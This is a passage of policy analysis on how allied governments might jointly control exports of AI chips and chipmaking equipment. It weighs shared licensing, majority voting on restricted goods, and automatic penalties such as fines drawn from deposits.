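Under shared licensing, a supplier's government would need the agreement of a joint body or a second member before approving a sale to an outsider. This addresses the largest weakness in the record so far, because other members could have blocked the H200 licences. It would also have applied to China's later reactor sales to Pakistan, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not prevent. But governments regard export licences as part of national security. Washington would have to give foreign officials a veto over Nvidia's sales, and the Dutch government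 is already resisting an attempt to take away its control over such decisions.

The members would also need a way to update the list of restricted goods, since new chips appear faster than Wassenaar's members can agree to control them. Majority voting would be much quicker than consensus. If five members each had one vote, three could add a new chip in days, and no single government could block the addition. The members could require unanimity to remove an item, so that a temporary majority could not lift a restriction.

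But a vote cannot make an unwilling supplier comply. If the other four outvoted the Netherlands on EUV machines, it would still be up to Dutch officials to refuse the licences. Majority voting works better for goods that several members make than for those that only one can supply.

Automatic penalties are meant to deal with a member that ignores the rule. Under the MATCH Act's version, if an ally earned an exemption and then weakened its controls, the Commerce Department would have to reimpose American controls within 60 days of determining that the ally had done so. American officials would still make that decision, and Sjoerdsma's appeal to the administration shows how an ally might persuade them not to act. A treaty could give the decision to inspectors, or start the penalty on a fixed date unless the members voted to stop it.

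The penalty would be least credible against the most important suppliers. If members cut ASML off from American parts, they would soon run short of the machines they need to make their own chips. If they stopped buying from Nvidia, they would lose most of their AI hardware. Fines would do less damage to the members imposing them, and members could take the money from a deposit that each supplier's government had paid when it joined. But a government that expected to earn more from the outsider than it had deposited could accept the fine and allow the sales anyway.
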